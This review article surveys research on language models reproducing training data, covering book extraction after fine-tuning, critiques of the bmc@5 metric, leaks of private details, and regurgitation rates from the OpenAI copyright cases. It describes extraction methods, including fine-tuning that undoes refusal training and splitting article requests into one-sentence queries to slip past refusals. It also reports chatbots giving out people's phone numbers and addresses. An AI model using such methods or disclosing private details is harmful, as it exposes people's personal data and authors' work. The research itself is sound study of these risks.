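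The researchers used a small language model to measure how predictable the matching text was. It was somewhat more predictable than the rest of the models' writing, as expected if it contains many common phrases. Barmina and colleagues also found evidence that short matches arise easily. They checked that none of their ordinary prompt sentences appeared whole in the training data, but the sentences still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The longest shared run was 49 tokens.

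Aerni and colleagues tried to separate memorization from common phrasing by asking models for news articles about real events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorization contributed a good deal. The models can't have memorized reports of the later events, so much of the overlap in those articles probably came from the standard phrases of news writing or from older articles. There were only 20 prompts for each set of events, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

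### Do people copy less?

The researchers also measured overlap in human writing, using stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. They gave the models the same kinds of task. For all three kinds of writing, the median human text had no matching run of 50 characters. The models' median overlap was as high as 7.5%, although for the GPT models it was also zero on creative writing.

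Film reviews were an exception, with a human average of over 7%. Most people copied nothing, but a few produced some of the most extreme copying in the study. Of the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 repeated older IMDb reviews and 21 came from other websites.

The comparison suggests that the models reused more existing text than people typically do. It may exaggerate the difference, though, because a single typo or unusual spelling breaks an exact match, and casual Reddit posts probably have more of both than chatbot answers do.

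A person who plagiarizes a review also knows they are doing it, while someone who asks a chatbot for a tutorial may unknowingly publish a copied passage. The models openly quoted some text, but they sometimes named the wrong source or none.

### Telling a model to be original

An instruction might be enough to stop copying that nobody wants. Aerni and colleagues tested two system prompts on some of their tasks. One was a general prompt, adapted from Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3 Opus, that didn't mention originality. The other told the model not to write anything that already existed on the internet.

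The general prompt reduced average overlap slightly, and the specific one often reduced it much more. For the Llama 3.1 models, average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6%. The averages for the GPT and Claude models fell less, but still by at least three percentage points.

The prompts had less effect on the longest copies. With the general prompt, runs of more than about 100 characters were as common as before. The specific prompt made some of the long runs rarer and shortened the longest one, but under both prompts the models still occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters, or more than 100 words.

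One possible reason is that a model can avoid a common phrase by wording it differently, but to avoid a memorized passage it has to detect that it is reciting. The study didn't test this explanation. Code is also harder to vary than prose, since changing a program may break it.

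## Does further fine-tuning bring suppressed text back?

Models are sometimes trained again after the developer's refusal training. OpenAI, Google and other companies let paying customers fine-tune some of their models, which means training a private copy further on examples the customer supplies. A publisher might do this to get text in its house style. If memorized passages are still in the weights, this training could make the model reproduce them again, even when none of the new examples contain them.

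Researchers have shown that further fine-tuning can bring suppressed text back. They disagree about how much comes back because they disagree about how many words in a row a model has to copy for a match to be meaningful.

### Teaching a chatbot to continue text again

Nasr and colleagues first ran a standard test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which runs of at least 50 tokens copied from training data made up only 0.02% of the output. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model to continue a text, as a base model does, instead of replying to it. After that, it produced training data more than 900 times as often. In the strongest version of the experiment, more than 23% of attempts produced a copied passage. The researchers could also recover specific target documents, such as books and news articles.

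The study, including the repetition method, cost less than $300. Its figures are for older models, from late 2023 and early 2024, but the weakness may be harder to fix than the one behind the repetition method. Developers can block strange inputs, but many customers have legitimate reasons to want a model that continues text in a certain style. Nasr and colleagues thought a fix would require significant changes to fine-tuning services.

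As Cooper points out, such a test should count only text from the model's earlier training. The customer already has the examples used for fine-tuning, so a model that repeats them leaks nothing new to the customer. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy, so it did not affect people using the ordinary ChatGPT. But if a company builds a product on a fine-tuned copy, everyone who uses the product gets the altered model.

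### Turning summaries into scenes

Nasr and colleagues set out to undo the chatbot's training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026, since revised) tested whether more ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. The researchers trained models to expand a plot summary into a full scene, a task that commercial writing assistants for novelists also perform.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all now older models, on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the characters' names and the order of events. They then fine-tuned each model to write the excerpts from their summaries. Finally, they gave the model summaries from a book left out of the fine-tuning and had it write 100 versions of each excerpt.

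For 30 of the books, the models were fine-tuned on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they were fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. A model that reproduces *The Hunger Games* after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels can't have learned its text from them.

The models here received only a description of what happens in each excerpt, whereas in earlier tests Ahmed and colleagues gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue.

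### A score built from five-word matches

The researchers measured copying with a score they call book memorization coverage, or bmc@5. A program compares everything the model wrote with the whole book and marks every run of at least five matching words. It removes stretches of five or more words that also appear in the summary, then discards any remaining piece shorter than five words. The score is:

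bmc@5 = words of the book inside at least one remaining match / all words in the book

The program combines matches from all 100 versions of every excerpt. A word counts as covered if any one version matched it, and different versions can cover neighboring words. A model can therefore score 80% without writing 80% of the book in one piece, or even giving a single answer that closely resembles the original.

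Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.36% on average, and its longest copied run in any book was 26 words. Because of the cost, the researchers ran this baseline in full only on GPT-4o, but a preliminary check suggested that the other two models behaved the same way.

GPT-4o got this low score without refusing, by writing a scene with the right characters and events in new words. Its later training had apparently made new phrasing more likely than the original text. Small changes to the probability of each word could be enough for that, because they multiply over a long passage. If so, modest fine-tuning in the other direction would bring the passage back.

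The models scored an average of 35.2% after fine-tuning on the same author and 48.5% after fine-tuning on Murakami. The second group of books scored higher, probably because it contains more bestsellers, which tend to appear more often in training data. The paper's headline claim that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book refers to the top of the range, where GPT-4o scored 91.9% on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.9% on *Twilight*, and Gemini scored 85.1% on *Sapiens*. At the low end, GPT-4o scored 19.6% on Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*.

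The paper also reports the longest run of matching words in any single answer, which is much easier to interpret. GPT-4o's longest run was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*. DeepSeek's was 452, from *A Game of Thrones*, and Gemini's was 445, from *Sapiens*.

### Does it matter what the model trains on?

The effect also occurs with authors other than Murakami. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, the coverage scores differed from the Murakami results by only 3% on average. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels also worked about as well in a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. A customer could therefore cause this effect without training on any copyrighted book.

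The researchers then replaced the novels with short synthetic stories written by a GPT model. The table shows results for *The Handmaid's Tale*. The figures for synthetic stories are those Cooper cites from an earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | bmc@5 | Longest run in one answer | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | nothing | 6.3% | 18 words | 0 |
| GPT-4o | synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words | 0 |
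| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 words | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8% | 326 words | 589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 words | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6% | 244 words | 142 |

The researchers' explanation is that published novels, unlike synthetic stories, overlap with the models' pretraining data. Training a model again on familiar text would then restore its access to other things it learned at the same time. They cite separate work in which repeating pretraining data during fine-tuning revived earlier knowledge, even when the new task was unrelated.

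Cooper suggests that training on literary prose may instead make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the kind of sentence a novelist would write. This could explain some of the difference in bmc@5, but not the difference in long runs, because literary skill alone wouldn't lead a model to match Atwood's exact wording for 425 words.

However, the comparison covers only one book, and the results are more mixed than the paper suggests. The revised paper says that training on synthetic stories produced "virtually no long verbatim spans." That is true of GPT-4o, but Gemini and DeepSeek still copied runs of 64 and 90 words. Either fine-tuning can release some memorized text even when the fine-tuning data doesn't overlap with the pretraining data, or these two models would have copied those passages without fine-tuning. The paper has no full baseline for them, so it can't show which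 explanation is right.

### One model at three stages

OpenAI and Google don't release their base models, so nobody outside the companies can check how much text GPT-4o or Gemini would have reproduced before assistant training. Meta published both the base and assistant-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could measure how much of the same books each version reproduced.

| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | bmc@5 |
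|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the Murakami text was in English.

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of the test books. If the fine-tuned model could reproduce long passages from those books, the passages must already have been in its weights at the middle stage, when it appeared able to reproduce little of them. This fits the argument that training a model to behave as an assistant suppresses memorized text without removing it. It also fits the results from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which completed only 3.5% of passages that it had produced under other conditions.

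The drop in the middle row is also a success for instruction training. Someone using the finished Llama model as Meta released it would have obtained far less of these books. But further training removed the protection, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights they can download.

The percentages in the table are less certain than the pattern, because they use the same five-word matches as the rest of the study.

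### Cooper's objections

In September 2026, Cooper published a detailed critique of the study, objecting to bmc@5 and therefore to the claim that models reproduced most of a book. Current and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases had been asking about the study and wanted to cite it as evidence. Cooper isn't a neutral critic, having helped write the studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues, which measured copying in other ways. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring memorized text back, finds it very plausible that it could reveal huge amounts, and considers the runs of hundreds of words genuine extraction.

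Five words in a row can easily match by chance. The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words. The released code lowers the five-word threshold slightly by splitting contractions, so that "don't" counts as two words. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered. The models also wrote 100 versions of everything, so each book was compared with roughly 100 times its own length of text.

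Fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 47.2% coverage of John Grisham's *The Client*, but its longest copied run from the excerpt it was describing was 20 words. Cooper found 24 combinations of book and model, out of 243, with coverage between 20% and 51% and no such run longer than 20 words.

A second objection concerns the summaries. They were detailed, kept the original order of events and often contained phrases from the book. The program removes only stretches of five or more words that the answer shares with the summary, so a model can still rebuild a sentence from smaller pieces. An invented example shows how. Suppose a novel contains this sentence:

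*Marta locked the shop and walked back to the harbor in the rain.*

The summary says that Marta closes her shop and walks through the rain to the harbor. A model that has never seen the novel writes two versions:

1. *She pulled down the shutter **and walked back to the harbor in the rain**, humming.*
2. ***Marta locked the shop and** went to find her brother.*

The first version matches nine words in a row and the second matches five. Neither match shares five consecutive words with the summary, so nothing is removed. Together, the two matches cover all 13 words of the original sentence, so it scores 100%. Yet the model has memorized nothing, because Marta, the shop, the rain and the harbor all came from the summary, and the rest is ordinary English.

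Cooper found an instruction in the released code that pushed GPT-4o further in this direction. The instruction, which the paper doesn't mention, told the model to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail.

The best way to measure this problem would be a negative control on books the models can't have seen, such as the new novel that Ahmed and colleagues used. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't include one. Its test with synthetic stories changed what the models were fine-tuned on, but it still measured extraction of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they had probably seen in pretraining. Cooper also notes that the earlier version of the paper described the result of that test as "near-zero extraction," even though GPT-4o scored 19.4%, which would count as nearly a fifth of the book elsewhere in the study.

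### What the revised paper adds

The current revision of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains several analyses relevant to Cooper's objections, although it doesn't cite the critique and so isn't a direct reply. One of them breaks down matches by length, which Cooper had found missing. It counts each covered word under the length of the longest match that includes it.

| Length of match | Trained on Murakami, tested on other authors | Trained and tested on the same author |
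|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

This largely confirms Cooper's suspicion. In the tests on other authors, about three-quarters of the covered words never appeared in a match of ten or more words. Between 5.6% and 11.7% of the covered words would meet the usual standard of about 37 words. Since average coverage was 48.5%, matches of 50 words or more make up roughly 2.7% of a typical book in that group, compared with about 0.6% in the same-author tests.

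The revision also estimates how high the score can go by chance. The researchers first compared 30 of the books with other, unrelated books. On average, 0.9% of the words fell in matches of five or more words. They then compared each book with what the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated one. That average was 11.1%, which is well below the 35.2% and 48.5% averages but high enough that chance accounts for a noticeable part of the scores.

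The original GPT-4o averaged about 7% on the same 30 books when it worked from summaries of those books. Fine-tuned models matched more of a book than that even when writing about a different story. Some of the increase after fine-tuning therefore comes from prose that sounds more like a published book, as Cooper suspected.

These controls account for common phrases but do little about the problem of the summaries. A summary of one novel doesn't give the model the names, places or events of another, so in the invented example the model would be unlikely to mention Marta or the harbor. The control would therefore give a low score even if leaked wording caused many of the matches in the main experiment.

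In another new analysis, the researchers tested more directly whether wording leaked through the summaries caused the copying. If it did, excerpts whose summaries reveal more should produce longer matches. The researchers compared four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt with the length of the longest match for that excerpt, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. All the correlations were close to zero, and the largest was 0.08.

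This is good evidence that the summaries aren't responsible for the longest matches. The evidence is weaker for bmc@5, which consists mostly of matches of five to nine words, because a model could rebuild dozens of short matches from an excerpt's summary without affecting the longest one. The summaries did reveal a good deal, including 57% of the names in an average excerpt.

### The long passages

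The study's strongest results don't depend on short matches. The revision lists the five book-model pairs in which matches of 50 words or more made up the largest share of coverage.

| Book | Model | bmc@5 | Share of the book in matches of 50+ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
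| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

These matches exceed the usual minimum of about 37 words, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o could reproduce more than two-thirds of *Coraline* in substantial pieces. Before fine-tuning, the longest run of text it reproduced from that book was 11 words.

These are extreme cases, but shorter stretches of real copying were common. For 66 of the 81 books, at least one of the three models reproduced a run of 50 words or more in a single answer. The exceptions include two Grisham thrillers, several recent romances and Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, for which no model produced a run longer than 19 words.

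The models also reproduced passages that the summaries they were given did not describe. Among GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt. These runs are especially good evidence of memorization because a summary can hardly leak the wording of a passage it doesn't describe. The passages tended to resemble the summarized scene in meaning, which suggests that a related subject can be enough to trigger recall.

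To check whether the long runs were famous quotations that appear all over the web, the researchers searched for the 50 longest runs from each book in two public web collections totaling more than eight trillion tokens. About 61% of the runs did not appear there word for word. Many turned up once the search ignored capitals and punctuation, but roughly 13% of those longer than 150 words were still missing. Of the 81 books, 80 were in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete copies.

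### The short matches

The rest of the coverage is much harder to interpret. For *The Client*, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.7% to 47.2% after fine-tuning, while the average for chance matches was 11.1%. The model may have memorized many short fragments of the novel, or become better at rebuilding sentences from detailed summaries, or both. A score based on five-word matches can't distinguish between these explanations.

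Two other findings are consistent with memorization but open to the same doubt. Books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, had higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Memorization would produce this pattern because popular books appear more often in training data, but popular fiction may also contain more stock phrases. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 12.0% on *Fifty Shades of Grey* and 4.0% on Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*.

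The three models also agreed closely about which books they could cover, with correlations of at least 0.90, and often about which words. The researchers attribute this to shared training data. However, all three worked from the same summaries, so leaked wording would also have pushed their scores up and down together. (Google's filter against recitation blocked some of Gemini's answers and lowered its scores for those books.)

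A test on novels published after the models' training ended would largely resolve this. If they scored around 11%, memorization would explain most of the 48.5% average, but if they scored around 40%, it would explain little of it. The revision doesn't include such a test. Until someone runs one, the claim that models can reproduce 85–90% of a book rests on a score with an unknown rate of false positives. Under a much stricter standard, most of the claim holds up for *Coraline*, but almost none of it does for *The Client*.

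### Who would get a book this way?

The study suggests that users could extract large parts of a book "with little effort" and that the results could replace the original. Cooper finds this unconvincing, even assuming every match is genuine. The copied pieces are scattered through text that isn't in the book, and someone would need the book itself to write the summaries, pick out the copied pieces, and put them in order.

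Cost is another obstacle. Cooper estimates that generating all the text from GPT-4o cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book. Fine-tuning added only around $300 in total. Cooper had urged the researchers to report their costs before the paper came out, but the revision still gives no total.

But most of that money paid for measurement. A novelist using a writing tool would ask for one or two versions of a scene instead of 100, and at Cooper's prices a single version of every scene in a book would cost less than $2. The novelist wouldn't be trying to copy anything and might not recognize a paragraph from someone else's novel. The researchers raise this risk for people who fine-tune a model to imitate an author's style, since a similar theme could be enough to make the model reproduce that author's sentences. They tested only summaries made from the books themselves,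 so it is still unknown how often an original outline would have the same effect.

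## Are private details and paywalled articles better protected than books?

Most of the evidence so far comes from well-known novels. Models seem to reproduce private details and news articles less often, but mainly because they memorize less of them. Both are harder to block with refusals and filters than novels are.

| | Famous novel | Paywalled article | Private detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in training data | Often many | One, or many if other sites republished it | Often one |
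| Signs that it is protected | Title, author, characters | Headline and style, but the paywall isn't part of the text | Almost none in the detail itself |
| Can a filter hold a list? | Yes, from publishers' files | Yes, with new articles every day | Only by collecting the private details |

Repetition appears to matter more than the kind of text. Wei and colleagues inserted texts into their models' training data up to 256 times each. An 8-billion-weight model assigned a measurably higher probability to a news-like passage after four copies, but began to reproduce such passages exactly only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, the model could identify a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name. Models reproduced passages from popular books only slightly more easily than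 passages from obscure books with the same number of copies, which suggests that popularity matters mainly because popular books are copied more often.

Models can also reveal personal facts they learned from reworded text. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies, the models could still supply the details. After many repetitions in training, prompts containing only a name worked better on these models than on models trained on exact copies. A filter that looks for copied passages would miss such answers.

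A filter could block anything formatted like a phone number or an email address, but it would also block the local pharmacy's number, because the digits don't show whether a number is an office line or a personal cell.

### What refusals catch and miss

Chatbots now often decline plain requests for private details. In January 2026, Sherman (2026) reported in *Dear Chatbots* that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused to provide someone's home address. This was an easy test because the request named nobody, so the chatbots had no particular address to withhold. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named specific people-search websites, while ChatGPT at first gave only general types of sources.

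The journalist Matt Novak ran a harder test with a real name, described in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026). Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Gemini withheld Novak's phone number, three of them under repeated pressure. ChatGPT gave a real but outdated number and address for Novak, apparently from an online PDF of a public-records request. It also gave the number of another Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. Perplexity masked an email address but gave out Novak's username on the messaging app Signal.

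A test of one person's details can't establish a refusal rate, and other tests have had different results. Sherman cites a December 2025 test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private individuals. Grok may have improved before Novak's test, or its answers may depend on the person asked about and the wording of the request.

Chatbots can leak private information even when nobody asks for it. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, from November 2026, describes a Spanish man who received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months. Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his personal number as the contact for pharmacies and other businesses. Refusal training can't prevent this mistake, because a chatbot should answer someone who asks for a pharmacy's number.

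### Recalled or guessed?

A model can produce a correct email address without having memorized it. Email addresses are far shorter than the usual 50-token minimum for counting text as memorized, and anyone can guess that Maria Jensen's address might be maria.jensen at a popular mail service.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to separate recall from such guesses. They measured how much of a detail the prompt already gave away:

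overlap = longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the detail / length of the detail

For example, if the prompt contains a fax number that shares the first nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9.

The researchers tested three older multilingual base models, with up to 13 billion weights, in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

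Prompts built around a person's name worked even less often. With these, the largest model recovered 0.06% of the email addresses and less than 0.01% of the phone numbers. Across the models, about 80% of the recovered addresses were at large public services, mainly Gmail, and most were based on the owner's name. The models could also complete addresses that weren't in their training data when the prompt contained enough clues, which is strong evidence of guessing.

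However, this method probably undercounts memorization. The low-overlap test excludes addresses that are easy to guess, even if the model memorized them. The models were also small by current standards. In 2023, ChatGPT, a larger model, produced real phone numbers and email addresses without a prompt that hinted at them.

A private detail that a model guesses correctly can harm the person concerned as much as one it has memorized. But the distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because removing an address from the training data won't stop a model from inferring it from a name.

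### An early attack on email addresses

The same uncertainty affects an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), described in *The Janus Interface*. They reported that getting past the model's refusals mostly produced invented personal details. After they fine-tuned the model on ten real examples, it recovered nearly 70% of the email addresses they tested. They argue that fine-tuning restored associations between names and addresses that the model seemed to have forgotten.

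The work became publicly known when the team extracted the email addresses of more than 30 *New York Times* employees. One of them wrote a *Times* article about receiving the researchers' warning, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024). According to Business Today (2023), 80% of the work addresses tested were correct.

Work email addresses are weak evidence of recall, though, because employers usually build them from names in a standard way, and a model could learn the pattern from a few examples. In tests on the much older GPT-2, Chen and colleagues recovered up to 35.19% of the private email addresses in one collection but only 2.08% of the social security numbers in another. Guesswork may explain part of the gap, since nobody can work out a social security number from a name, but the collections also differed in other ways.

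### One person's address can expose another's

Whether a model reveals an email address also depends on the other addresses in its training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from Enron's archive into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. They fine-tuned small models on this text, mainly GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), and prompted them with 25,000 unrelated scraps of web text. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in both the fine-tuning data and the output.

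The model reproduced some addresses only after it had trained on other, similar ones. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the extracted addresses. Across the training runs, 177 addresses surfaced this way. Names seemed to be the trigger, because when the researchers repeated the relevant stretch of training without text containing the names in those addresses, all but 10 stopped appearing.

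They then trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. They extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of them and 283 from one trained on all of them, so doubling the data produced about five times as many leaks. Adding addresses also made the existing ones more likely to leak. In the most extreme case, the number extracted from the original group rose about 7.5-fold.

Removing addresses from the training data also exposed new ones. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained. The new model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the first model hadn't. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Repeating the training without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses, so random variation alone doesn't explain the result.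 A company that honors a customer's deletion request could therefore expose other customers' addresses.

Some of these addresses may again be guesses. A model that has seen many Enron addresses could combine a common first name and surname correctly by chance, and it would guess correctly more often after training on more addresses. The experiments also didn't test refusals, since the prompts contained no requests for private details.

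### Private details in the conversation

An assistant also handles personal information that was never in its training data. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined these saved entries and found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in another category, which covers especially sensitive matters such as health. GPT-4o labeled the entries and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average, so both figures are approximate.

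The model receives these details in its input, so it does not need to recall them from training. It has to determine who should see them. For example, a user's medical history may belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to an employer.

Ordinary fine-tuning can badly weaken this judgment. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 examples of office-assistant work, each with two equally effective answers. In the cautious answer, the assistant asks permission before using the user's emails or files, while in the proactive one it uses whatever seems relevant without asking. Neither set of answers contains a privacy violation, because an office assistant may reasonably have such access.

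The researchers fine-tuned six models, all now outdated, on one set or the other. They then tested the models on 493 unrelated scenarios in which the model had to choose whether to share something. Models trained on the proactive answers lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1%. (These are relative losses, so a fall from 90% to 72% would be a 20% loss.) Models trained on the cautious answers lost less than 1.5%. On a separate test of whether a model wrongly brought up information from earlier conversations, the proactive models lost about 15% on average.

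Existing datasets had smaller but similar effects. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy on the sharing scenarios.

| Fine-tuned on | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on grade-school math problems caused no measurable loss, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the harm. Goel and colleagues suspect that the harmful datasets train a model to treat any information it can access as available to use. The code contains no personal information, but training on code that prints every variable may produce the same habit.

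A developer could easily miss the change. After training on the emotional or customer-support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge held steady or improved. Removing the tenth of the emotional conversations that seemed to do the most damage cut GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. In the sharing test, a model picks an option, so the scores don't measure how often a working assistant would send private details to the wrong person.

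### News articles, one sentence at a time

The most direct evidence on paywalled news comes from *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (Su, Vellore and colleagues, 2024). They split the task of copying an article into innocuous requests for one sentence each. They tested two commercial models of the time, which they didn't name, on 3,723 *New York Times* articles and 1,349 *Wall Street Journal* articles.

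The study's first round covered the opening ten sentences of every article, and the two later rounds focused on articles that had already produced at least a near match. *Extracting Training Data from Chatbots* (2024), a summary from the researchers' company, Robust Intelligence, gives results for both models.

| | Model α | Model β |
|---|---|---|
| *Times* articles with at least one matching sentence | 73 (2.0%) | 11 (0.3%) |
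| *Times* articles with over 20% recovered | 6 | 2 |
| *Journal* articles with at least one matching sentence | 7 (0.5%) | 3 (0.2%) |

These rates are low, and they still overstate what someone without the article could obtain, because in the final round the researchers gave the model all the earlier sentences of an article and asked for the next one. Ahmed and colleagues gave the model much less help, supplying only one short opening for each book.

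A matching sentence could also be as short as eight words, so Su and colleagues checked how many matches might be coincidental. They ran the first round on 900 *Times* articles from 2024, after both models' training data ended. When about one word in ten was allowed to differ, model α matched at least one sentence in 23% of the older articles and 18% of the new ones. Near matches are therefore almost useless as evidence that a model memorized *Times* articles.

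Exact matches are more convincing evidence of recall for model α, which produced them for 18 of the older articles and none of the new ones. Model β produced them for 8 of 3,723 older articles and 1 of 900 new ones, too few to tell recall from chance. The study reports no comparison with new articles for the final round, where the prompts revealed much more.

Quotations could also have caused false matches, because a politician's words may appear in hundreds of places. The researchers asked the models to write new articles from summaries and checked which original quotations appeared. For model α, original quotations appeared for 45 of the 146 articles in the final round. None of the articles with more than 20% recovered was among those 45, so the few articles above 20% probably do reflect memorization.

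Su and colleagues suggest that splitting the task works because a model may not recognize that many harmless requests add up to copying an article. A request for one sentence resembles a request for a lawful quotation, though Anthropic's newer rule against reproducing even partial passages would cover such a request. The study doesn't show how many refusals splitting avoided, because it includes no matching set of direct requests for whole articles.

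The low rates don't show that news is better protected than books, either. Su and colleagues used a broad sample of articles, and models also reproduce little of most books in a broad sample.

### Text fetched from the web

An assistant with web access can copy an article that the model never memorized. Software fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, and the model copies from it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that the result looks identical to memorized text. In a complaint filed in May 2026, CNN alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was on the same screen.

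Publication dates can help distinguish the two. If an assistant reproduces a long passage that first appeared after the model's training ended, the text must have come from its input. Cited sources can also help. In the Futurism test, some of Grok's answers credited home addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. This suggests that Grok had looked the addresses up. ChatGPT's answer about Novak also seems to have come from a search.

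Rijo notes that the news publishers suing OpenAI treat training on an article and using it to support an answer as separate acts of copying.

Removing an article from the model's weights won't prevent this kind of copying, because the assistant retrieves the text again with each request. The developer has to control which pages the assistant opens and how much of them it repeats. This copying is in one respect easier to catch than memorized text, since the software has the full page and can compare the answer with it. But a limit on the length of copied text does little to protect a home address, which may take up only one line. The assistant has to avoid looking up the address or recognize that it shouldn't pass it on.

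## How often does it happen in ordinary use, and how do courts weigh the safeguards?

Most of the tests so far measured what researchers could deliberately extract from a model. The best evidence on what ordinary users get comes from the lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, a dozen similar cases, including the one the *New York Times* brought in 2023, went to a single federal judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in April 2025. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identifying details removed, and experts for both sides searched them for text from the plaintiffs' articles and books.

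Each side wrote its filings to win the case, and OpenAI is the source even for the rates it attributes to the publishers' experts.

### Twenty-four cases in 20 million chats

In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, filed on September 4, 2026, OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation of the publishers' articles. That is about one in every 833,000 chats. The table compares this rate with those OpenAI attributes to the publishers' experts.

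| Expert for | Rate of regurgitation | Cases per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The *Times* and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis, an online publisher | 0.00002% | 200 |
| The Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |

The experts may not all have counted the same thing. One case in 20 million chats would be 0.000005%, so The Intercept's rate can't be a share of those chats. Its expert may have counted individual answers, and the sample contains about 95 million of them. If the expert for the *Times* did the same, 0.00011% would mean roughly 100 copied answers, about four times the number of cases OpenAI's expert found. Each publisher's expert also presumably searched only for that publisher's work, and The Intercept's archive is much smaller than that of the *Times*.

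According to OpenAI, the longest copied passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. Many of the 24 cases may therefore fall below the usual minimum of about 37 words. Some could be stock phrases or widely quoted remarks.

OpenAI (2026) reports similar results in a companion brief about 212 books by authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. Its expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim cases in the same 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00007%. Twelve were no longer than 32 words, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The authors' side found 31 cases in a larger, overlapping sample of 108 million chats, which is an even lower rate. (OpenAI adds that no passage exceeded 0.017% of a book. For the 122-word passage, that would require a book of more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.)

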